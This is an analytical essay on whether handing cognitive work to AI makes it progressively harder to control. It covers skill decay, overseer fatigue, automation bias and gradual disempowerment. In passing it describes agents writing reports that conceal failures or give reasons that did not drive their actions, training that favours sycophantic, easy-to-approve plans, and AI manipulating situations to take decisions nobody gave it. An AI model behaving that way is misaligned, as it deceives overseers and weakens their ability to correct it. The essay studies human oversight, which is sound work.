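# Whether automating cognitive work makes advanced AI progressively harder to control

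## What the claim says and what "control" means

People have handed physical labour to machines for centuries, and more recently they have begun to hand over cognitive work, meaning judging, planning, designing, writing, analysing or checking. The erosion argument is the claim that each further year of this handover weakens human control, leaving people less able to direct, correct or stop the AI systems that do the work. The machines need not be hostile for this to happen, only good enough or cheap enough that people keep giving them more to do. Formal arguments for loss of control start instead from theorems about power-seeking (acting to gain resources or influence because these help with many different goals) and about what anyone can verify in a computer program.

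In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started a software product in an empty code repository, under a rule that no person would write any of the code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all of it. (An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction.) *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had about a million lines of code. It had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague would normally read before they join the main code. That is an average of about 670 lines per change. The team averaged 3.5 changes per engineer per day, so an engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day to check everything their own agents produced.

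The engineers' capacity to check the product had become the bottleneck, so they passed almost all review to other agents and made human review optional. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, but they couldn't keep up, and background agents took over the cleaning. When Codex got stuck, the engineers worked out what tool or instruction it lacked and had Codex write the fix.

Lopopolo reports that this works well. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product, and the team estimates that building it took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. But the team's control could still weaken each year. The engineers might lose their feel for code they never write, and new colleagues might never acquire it. Output might keep growing while the hours available for checking stay the same. And because the team organizes the code for Codex to read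 first and people second, it could become code that only Codex can change with reasonable effort. Five months is too short to tell whether any of this will happen. Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know how the design of a system written entirely by agents will hold up over years.

### The argument in five premises

A compact statement of the general worry comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), where "x-risk" stands for a risk to humanity's existence or long-term future, runs as follows in paraphrase:

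1. AI systems will become far better than people at making decisions.
2. Where competence matters, people will therefore give most decisions to AI systems.
3. AI systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody gave them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will go badly by human values.

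"Better" can mean higher quality, lower cost or greater speed, and speed alone was enough for the OpenAI team.

The word "progressively" applies to premise 4. Premise 2 also describes a gradual change, but a gradual handover does no harm if people keep control of what they hand over. AI Impacts' wording of premise 4 covers only the end state, in which machines already make most decisions. The erosion argument needs a gradual version, in which each additional share of decisions that goes to machines makes the outcome harder for people to steer. A stronger version adds feedback, so that the control people lose this year makes next year's loss larger.

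Premise 3, by contrast, assumes that AI systems make decisions against or beyond their instructions. It is similar to the argument from "competent non-aligned agents" in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which starts from machines whose goals conflict with human welfare. Someone who thinks engineers will solve that problem can drop premise 3 and still accept the erosion argument based on premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 5 is a judgement about how bad the result would be, and the claim that control gets harder does not depend on it.

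The claim that control becomes progressively harder is older than the list. In August 2014, in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2014) predicted that it would become "increasingly difficult for humans to directly control what happens" once machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. He expected the machines to vastly outnumber their human supervisors and to become increasingly better than them at planning. He imagined a minority of 7 billion people managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. Even if everyone on Earth did nothing but supervise, each person would oversee the equivalent of 1,000 workers, and then 10,000. Christiano described this part of the post as speculative. He also thought coordination, through regulation or among researchers,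 was more likely to prevent this loss of control than to prevent the faster growth and falling wages he also predicted.

The word "directly" is important in that sentence. A chief executive does not directly control what ten thousand employees do each day, and nobody concludes that the company is out of control. The main counterargument that AI Impacts lists is similar: people already own software that is far better than they are at its task and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will, and this does not generally seem to disempower them. Whether premise 4 holds depends on what control requires.

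### What control consists of

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that much of the literature warns of losing control without defining control. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals", ones that will not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and an honest lottery player does not control whether they win, because they cannot win reliably.

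They also separate whoever sets a goal from the system that pursues it, and define a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that returns "yes" when goal *g* is plausible and system *s* can reliably deliver it. People are in control of *g* if they have at least one system available for which *f* returns "yes". The worry about the OpenAI team is that every system that could deliver its product on its schedule probably now contains Codex, so the team's control of that goal can be no more secure than its control over Codex.

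Being in control takes four things, according to Chin and colleagues, and automation bears on each of them, sometimes for the better.

People must be able to set goals, and to change them when they fail or stop serving their purpose. Codex widened the range of goals that a handful of engineers could sensibly set. But changing goals may get harder, because an organisation that has spent heavily on an AI system fitted to certain goals may be reluctant to adopt new ones that would mean replacing it. The OpenAI team has fitted its documentation, automatic checks and code structure to agents.

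Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The engineers still set priorities and judge results, but Codex wrote the tests and defined the dashboards that show them how the product is doing. Codex can merge its own changes and is supposed to call in a person only when a matter needs judgement, so it must recognise when that is the case. Codex also makes the repairs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, on how far sensing has already shifted to the models. He wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on them "even to perceive the world", and that he himself barely looks at raw code.

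Control also requires capacity, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A system needs enough capacity to counter the disturbances its surroundings produce. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter can still fail in a blizzard. Capacity here means what a system will do in practice, not what it could do. An engineer who is able to understand a change but approves it without examining it has lost capacity in this sense, well before losing any skill. Automation can reduce people's capacity or increase the disturbances. It can also add capacity, as when OpenAI's background agents took over a cleaning job that had grown too large for the engineers to handle on Fridays.

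Finally, the parts of a system must pursue goals that serve the goal of the whole. Codex revises each change until all the agent reviewers approve it, which serves users only to the extent that the reviewers' standards match what users need. Lopopolo reports that Codex also copies patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, so the code drifts. The team now writes its standards into the repository as fixed rules and has agents scan for code that breaks them.

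### Control of the system and control of the outcome

"Loss of control" can mean that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can also mean that they can no longer steer the outcomes they care about, such as a reliable food supply or sound court verdicts. Chin and colleagues observe that most writing on the subject means control of the AI system and often implies that control of outcomes goes with it, without always showing how.

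Control of an AI agent and control of the outcome can each fail while the other holds. The OpenAI engineers can presumably switch Codex off, but if none of them could repair or extend a million lines of code that no person wrote, they would have complete control of the agent and very little control of the product. Courts already face a version of this problem, because fake evidence is easy to generate with AI and hard to expose. A swamped court loses control even though the AI systems may have done exactly what their users asked, and no machine gains the control it loses. In the other direction, a shepherd with a dog gets the flock home without commanding any particular sheep, and an agent may disregard an instruction without harming anything people care about.

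The objection from superior software is strong for outcomes that people can check for themselves. A driver does not need to understand a route-planning program, because she can see whether she has arrived. The objection is much weaker where nobody can tell, without the machine's help, whether they got the result they wanted. Users of the OpenAI product will notice if it crashes, but not if code that no person has read contains a security hole, at least until somebody exploits it.

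### Three routes to weaker control

Premise 4 still needs a mechanism. Writers on the subject have proposed three, which call for different remedies.

Control could decline even if the machines' output never grew, because the people overseeing them may get worse at it. People who supervise an automated process stop exercising the skills they would need to catch its mistakes, an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) puts it as "Oversight degrades the overseer". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the same problem as a central dilemma and calls for deliberate investment in training.

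The amount of work may also outgrow people's capacity to check it, even if the overseers stay as capable as ever. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021–2025 average. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had become the constraint there, an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems write anything that experts could not understand. They cite another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon and said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Better training would do little about this, but more reviewers would help, as would trustworthy tools for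 verification, which means establishing whether a piece of work is correct and does what people wanted.

The remaining possibility is that people would lose too much by taking the work back. They may know that their skills have faded or their checks have lapsed, and still carry on. If the OpenAI team's estimate of a tenfold time saving is right, the same people would need about four years to do by hand what took five months with agents, while a competitor that kept its agents would continue at the faster rate. Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to whole societies in 2025, under the name "gradual disempowerment". Reversal does happen, though. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that AI assistants handled two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again, as Chin and colleagues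 recount. Klarna could do so because plenty of people still know how to answer customers' questions, and reversal would have been harder for a firm that had waited until nobody could do the work.

These mechanisms can reinforce one another. A team with too much to check reads less, and people who read less lose skill, which makes it harder to go back to working without AI. If the feedback is strong, control keeps falling year after year. If it is weak, control may drop once and then level off, which would be a real loss but would not support the claim that AI becomes progressively harder to control.

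### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Informal arguments like the five premises show what the conclusion depends on, but not how fast skills decay or output grows. A mathematical model has to specify these rates and shows whether control levels off under those assumptions, but someone still has to measure the rates. The theorems about power-seeking and undecidability are certain within their own definitions, but people dispute whether real AI systems fit those definitions.

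Experiments can isolate a cause. In randomised trials that Chin and colleagues cite, Liu and colleagues gave some participants an AI assistant, withdrew it without warning, and found that these people then solved fewer problems than those who had never had one. But these trials measure the effect of brief use, while the erosion argument is about years. Field records, such as the detection rates of endoscopists who work with AI, can cover longer periods, though other things in a clinic also change over that time, which makes the effect of AI harder to isolate.

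Field records can also miss human review, because maintainers may look at a change without leaving a trace. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 84% had either no recorded review or review by agents alone. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among GitHub repositories with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Recorded human review of agents' code is therefore scarce, but this decline, at least over those nine months, is the opposite of what one would expect from the erosion argument.

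## The argument that overseers lose the skills oversight needs

In many process plants of the early 1980s, automatic controllers handled normal running while a human operator stood by for start-ups and faults. Designers who saw the operator as unreliable automated as much as they could. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this left operators with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate. Operators still had to make the rare, hard interventions, but without the daily work that had prepared them to do so.

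An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has long only monitored an automated plant may control it like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. People build a working understanding by acting and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

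Part of Bainbridge's argument holds even if operators keep their skills. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, then even an operator in perfect practice can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgement when the two disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer under these conditions "an impossible task".

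### Four ways to miss the same error

Suppose an engineer on the OpenAI team approves a change by Codex that opens a security hole. She may have forgotten how this kind of flaw works. She may understand the flaw but have lost track of what the surrounding code now does. Her attention may have lapsed after an hour of watching a log in which nothing happened. Or another agent may have already approved the change, and she relied on that approval. Only the first of these is a loss of skill. A refresher course could help an engineer who has forgotten how the flaw works, but not one who is bored and needs a break.

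Skill decay is slow. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. Those figures cover skills with a physical component, so they are only a rough guide to reviewing code or contracts, which has almost none. Older pooled data suggest that disuse harms performance on cognitive tasks more than on physical ones. Practice reverses the decay, and in early self-experiments with typing and juggling, people relearned a lapsed skill faster than they had first learned it, an advantage unavailable to someone who never had the skill.

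An operator can also lose track of the current situation without losing any skills. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who stop acting on a process and only receive information about it no longer have a clear picture of what it is doing. This can happen as soon as they stop acting, and they recover if they have time to look around. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Drivers of partly automated cars take over much faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an average of 2.7 seconds between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, although the averages of individual studies ran from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Understanding a road scene seems to take longer,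 so many drivers probably start steering before they know what is around them. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds.

People's attention starts to lapse within about half an hour. In 1943 Norman Mackworth investigated why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines by having people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. The paper also cites work in which people mostly became more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because the effort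 no longer seemed worthwhile, so some of the decline may not be a failure to see. *Sustaining student concentration* reviews tentative research suggesting that short breaks or a change of task can restore attention.

Automation bias can affect how people treat even the first piece of advice a machine gives, because checking takes effort and the machine is probably right. A long run of good advice strengthens the bias. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of about 55% in scenarios where pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. People trust a machine less after they see it fail, but their trust slowly returns. Training to reduce the bias has had mixed results.

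A test that records only whether people caught an error doesn't show why some missed it. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute to Bainbridge's paper of the same title, cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. The monitors may have done worse because they were less attentive or less aware of what the system was doing, rather than because they had lost skill. Lost skill is the natural explanation only if people still do worse when they are rested, briefed and working without the machine's advice.

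*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats deskilling as the accumulated effect of automation bias. It argues that each decision to let the machine handle a case may be sensible, but that together these decisions remove the practice that maintained the skill.

### When the user is also the overseer

The job of Bainbridge's operators was to look after the plant, whereas people who use an AI agent are trying to get something else done. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes them poorly placed to supervise the agent. While they pursue their own goal, they must also authorise the agent's actions, judge whether its choices are correct and safe, and foresee the consequences. They usually want the task finished, which gives them a reason to approve what the agent does.

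Agents that pause for permission before risky steps can ask so often that users stop reading the requests, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Mackworth's clock posed almost the opposite problem, because too little happened to hold anyone's attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly lists decision fatigue separately from automation bias and loss of skill. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires a little with each request from a guard, a program that decides which of an agent's actions need approval. In the model, a guard that refers more actions can be less safe, because the reviewer starts approving by reflex. This result comes from the model rather than from observing real reviewers, but it suggests that adding approval steps can reduce oversight.

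A user who wants to look more closely at what an agent did must read an enormous record of its written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose and their settings, and its exchanges with other programs. Parts of the record can change or disappear while the agent works. Mitchell and colleagues write that even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. Reading the agent's own summary is quicker, but agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures.

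### The training loop, link by link

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that tired overseers could make later models harder to oversee. They call this loop "potential" and support its links with separate studies, some much more relevant than others.

1. Extended use of AI weakens people's scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of AI users that report less critical thinking and more overreliance. For people who supervise agents over long periods, they rely more on self-reports.
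2. People whose scrutiny has weakened approve plans that sound good. Studies have found that users treat fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. It is an inference that they do so more after months of supervising an agent.
3. Developers train later models on those approvals. They do commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by how users respond. Whether a click on "approve" counts as a success in training is each developer's choice, and Mitchell and colleagues write this step as an "if".
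4. Training then favours plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and awkward details left out. The nearest evidence concerns sycophancy. Some chatbots endorse what users say more often than human judges do, and users prefer and trust those chatbots. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for agents' plans.
5. Plans that are easy to approve weaken scrutiny further. This is mostly conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues point to a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

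Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them, which could break the loop at the third link. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and they worry that this removes a human corrective. It does, but it also limits the harm from careless human approvals, so a developer that barely uses human feedback faces little risk from this loop.

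Some people argue that a decline in oversight will not matter because better-aligned systems will need less of it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Those requirements apply whether or not the loop exists. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that training on user preferences can't be the remedy if users prefer fluent, agreeable output that makes them less vigilant. This is persuasive only to the extent that developers train on those preferences.

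### Whether lost skill matters while the tools remain

Reviewers who become less skilled at working without AI might still review better with it, just as accountants who have forgotten long division are no worse at accountancy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) observes that people working with AI are often more capable than before. It finds only weak field evidence that they become less capable on their own: one disputed study of endoscopists, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

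The objection is strongest where answers are easy to check. Someone who can't solve an equation can still check the machine's answer by substituting it into the equation. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which concerns university mathematics, argues that checking a research-level argument or a model of a messy problem takes nearly the same competence as producing it. These are also the tasks people most want AI's help with. And a person who never developed that competence may not notice that a result needs checking. Lost skill should therefore weaken oversight most on tasks that have no simple test.

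Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools could narrow that gap. But they argue that explanations and activity logs still need a reader with judgement, which heavy use of AI may have weakened. An explanation can also be wrong, or persuade a reader who would otherwise have formed a different view. Nor does a better display make a reviewer less tired after a day of approving requests. These are good objections to relying on agents to explain themselves better. They are weaker against tools that do the checking, such as automated tests, which Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend for anything that does not require judgement. An AI reviewer helps more if it makes different mistakes from the agent whose work it reviews. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that checks which look independent may share the same errors.

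### Whether the decline compounds

The World Economic Forum article claims that automation bias, deskilling and legal rules that accept a nominal human reviewer compound one another. But individually, the psychological mechanisms seem to cause declines that level off. The decline Mackworth measured flattened after half an hour. People regain lost awareness when they catch up. Automation bias can grow while the machine performs well, but a visible failure interrupts it.

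The evidence on skill decay is mixed. The meta-analysis of physical skills found that losses grew with each month of disuse. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace training, found moderate to large losses after more than a day, but no clear linear relationship with the length of disuse. In either case, people can't lose more than they learned. One long-running survey suggests a decline among AI users. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence that they could verify answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1% over three waves. But their confidence could have fallen because they became more aware of how hard checking is, rather than because they got worse at it.

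An individual's skills would therefore most likely decline over months or a few years, with the decline slowing as less skill remains to lose. An organisation's skills could keep declining for several reasons. People who feel less capable may delegate more, and so practise less. Experienced staff retire, and their replacements may never have done the work themselves. The training loop, if it operates, would add to the decline with each new model.

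The systems also keep improving, so even an overseer who loses no skill will fall behind a machine that takes on harder work every year. The World Economic Forum article relies heavily on this widening gap, but the gap reflects Bainbridge's impossible task again rather than lost skill. Lost skill alone supports the claim that control drops, but at least one of these further processes is needed to support the claim that it keeps dropping.

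People might also learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They cite self-reports of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model. This is weak evidence of lasting harm, because reduced connectivity during assisted work doesn't show that a skill has been lost. Their better argument is that people may not have time to learn an agent's weaknesses before a more capable one replaces it.

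### Remedies and what they cost

Bainbridge proposed that operators maintain their skills by taking manual control for a short period in every shift, or by training on simulators where that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she also wanted operators to practise general strategies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI and alternate between doing the same task with and without it. The World Economic Forum article says institutions should require such practice instead of relying on people's good intentions.

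Mitchell and colleagues collect designs that counter automation bias by adding deliberate friction. Users write down their own view before they see the agent's output, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent can also wait for the user to explicitly verify a consequential step before taking it. To reduce fatigue, they suggest breaks, shared shifts, and having the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review as a whole. Employers can plant known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers are still checking it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

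Friction has other drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Extra checking can also make results worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance lowered overall performance because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

Practising by hand reduces output, though perhaps by less than one would expect. If agents really make the OpenAI team ten times as fast, engineers who spent one day in ten writing code by hand would lose about 9% of their output. They would keep their skills in better shape but have even less time to read what their agents produce.

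## The argument that competition and dependence make delegation hard to reverse

If a software company's engineers keep practising coding by hand, the company gives up some output, so a rival that skips the practice can charge less or ship sooner. That gives the first company a reason to drop the practice too, even if everyone who works there believes in it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of pressure could make people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system seizes power and there is no sudden jump in what AI can do.

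### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these institutions can't run without human labour and thought. This dependence may matter more than the steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For example, a customer in a rich country can reliably buy coffee, although few of the farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who supply it care about her. They work for money, and she has money because somebody pays her for useful work.

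Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and they can refuse. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, in that an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. An ideology that machines can spread might outlast its human followers.

Institutions continued to depend on people after earlier machines arrived because those machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but an accountant still decides which sums are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do both kinds of work. An institution that can run without people has much less reason to serve them. It may also follow its existing bad incentives more effectively. For example, a harmful industry that now struggles to recruit people would have no trouble finding competent AI workers.

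Delegation to AI could become hard to reverse even if nobody wants that outcome. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to firms that let AI systems make quicker decisions about investment and supplies. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, and almost nothing comparable applied to AI when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. Firms and students stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so some skills may decline before machines can do the work. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments, especially in defence.

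Competition pushes a firm towards the cheapest level of checking that its customers, insurers and regulators will accept, which isn't necessarily zero. An airline that stopped inspecting its engines, for example, would soon lose customers, its insurance or its permission to fly. Oversight can keep falling only if human checking keeps getting more expensive relative to the machine's work, or if outside demand for checking weakens.

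Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect weaker demand. Companies can escape restraint by influencing both the governments that would regulate them and the public opinion that would restrain those governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, and the more work they automate, the more money they will have to do so. Losing human control in one part of society can therefore cause losses of control in others.

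### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose companies replace most of their workers with AI systems. Wages and the tax revenue from them fall, while profits from AI grow. The government taxes those profits and pays everyone an income. This seems to solve the problem, since people have money again and businesses still have to please them.

A government funded by taxes on workers has a financial reason to keep them educated and productive, and it needs most of them to pay willingly. Kulveit and colleagues credit this kind of dependence with much of the historical growth of public schooling and political rights. A government funded by AI profits has less reason to maintain either.

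The state's citizens also have fewer ways to object. They can't strike if they have no jobs, or withhold taxes if they owe none. They can vote and protest, but the police may by then have AI systems that predict unrest and never refuse an order. And because citizens rely on the government for their income, it has leverage over them.

The government now relies on the AI companies for revenue. If a tenth of its revenue came from AI profits, switching off a dangerous class of systems for a year might mean a painful budget. If the share were seven tenths, the same decision could stop pensions and public salaries, so ministers would want much stronger evidence of danger before they acted. This dependence therefore affects the control of AI systems as well as how governments treat their citizens.

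The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and needs little tax from its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states to show that governments can become more independent of their citizens. These cases support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil and because it still taxes its citizens heavily. An established democracy that came to rely on AI profits might also remain one. But a heavily automated state might not need people to staff its ministries and army, as even an oil state does.

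Proposed remedies tend to fix one part of the problem and leave another in place. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) calls for a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Early legislation could protect people's incomes, but it would not reduce the government's reliance on AI revenue. Governments could also give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People's income from it would then not depend on annual redistribution, but they would have a personal reason to oppose any shutdown that hurt AI companies' profits.

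### When stopping costs too much

Several of these ideas are older than the 2025 paper. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano worried that machine learning would make it much easier to achieve what people can measure than what they care about. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in hugely profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into believing they had an effect on the world. Christiano thought some states might sharply slow their adoption of AI but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He also thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

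Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, used the term "human enfeeblement" for people becoming mentally or physically weaker because AI systems assist them or do their work. That risk is closer to the argument about lost skills, while another they listed, economic displacement, is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' thesis. If automated companies could sustain an economy without people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage" because it would have nothing the companies needed. Critch and Krueger also noted that shutting down a faulty system might be politically impossible if it ran something like food distribution.

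*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focuses mainly on dependence in its passage on "erosion of control". In its account, AI systems begin with emails and administrative chores, then run departments and supply chains. They work at a pace that only more AI can match. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes increasingly disruptive. A government that removed AI from its armed forces would be vulnerable to one that hadn't. Each step looks sensible at the time because it saves time or money.

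Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI to dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. The comparison is more reassuring than they seem to intend, because engineers still control the grid well. They can isolate a faulty line or replace a transformer while the rest keeps running. Dependence on a system is most dangerous when people also can't correct it. That could happen with AI if reviewers no longer understand what they are reviewing, so dependence makes the loss of skill more serious.

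How hard it is to stop delegating also depends on the alternatives people keep available. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A hospital whose staff can work on paper for a week can switch off a suspect system while somebody investigates. But the hospital has to pay for drills and spare staff every year, even when nothing goes wrong, and these costs are easy to cut when money is short.

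### The people who own the machines

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, accepts that AI could end human wages but does not accept that people as a whole would lose economic power. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), if automation goes far enough, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth, and the income goes to the machines' owners instead.

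Davidson (2025) points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that those owners are people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital. If they earn wages, companies can keep adding AI workers until competition drives the wages down to subsistence, which for a machine is roughly its running costs. If wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them. Davidson expects these dynamics to concentrate wealth heavily among a small fraction of people. He sees no competitive reason for that wealth to pass to AI systems, since an owner can let an AI system make money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds.

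In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that ownership might protect people less than this suggests. He argued that an investor may struggle to hold a fair share of a radically changing economy, and that property depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson answered that property already does. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf said that people would have more to lose, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The commenter also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

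Kulveit also argued that ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government uses it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors on the 2025 paper, gave a similar example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth.

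Other people have drawn different lessons from the same history. One commenter on Davidson's post objected that English kings didn't lose power gradually and quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which the commenter thought looks more like a violent AI takeover than a slow drift. Matthew Barnett, responding to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might even be good, since few people regret the decline of the aristocracy.

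All these examples involve people losing power to other people, who could own property and had interests of their own. AI systems could replace the aristocrats in the same way only if the systems came to own property or pursued aims that their owners did not share. The replies therefore don't answer Davidson's objection. They show that ordinary people's wealth could become insecure, but not why AI systems, rather than richer or better-connected people, would end up with it.

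### If AI systems do what people intend

Davidson also considers whether the thesis holds if AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what the people responsible for them intend. He argues that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and that aligned AI systems could warn them that they were about to lose power because of their rivalry. With so few people involved, he thinks a deal should be possible. He guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

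His objection separates control of AI systems from ordinary people's share of power. If a president could stop any AI system at will while other citizens had no say, AI would still be under human control, but most people would have very little power. The story of the AI-funded state leads fairly directly to such a society, but by itself it doesn't show that AI systems become harder to correct or stop. The arguments about competition and dependence are more relevant to that question because they apply to presidents and chief executives too. A chief executive may have full authority to slow down her company's AI systems but believe that doing so would ruin the company.

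Kulveit doubts that so few people are really in charge. He argues that the person at the top of a large institution often serves the institution more than it serves them. A government's AI systems might follow the interests of the state, leaving officials to approve whatever the systems proposed. If the systems followed the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested in the same discussion that some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Their rivals would then feel pressure to accept similar bargains. Leaders who wanted to cooperate could also fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

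In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and treats disempowerment as the default even if developers align AI with its users. He expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power. This is possible, since an AI system may do exactly as its owner says when told to compete as hard as it can. But the system's obedience alone does not show that owners could not change their instructions later.

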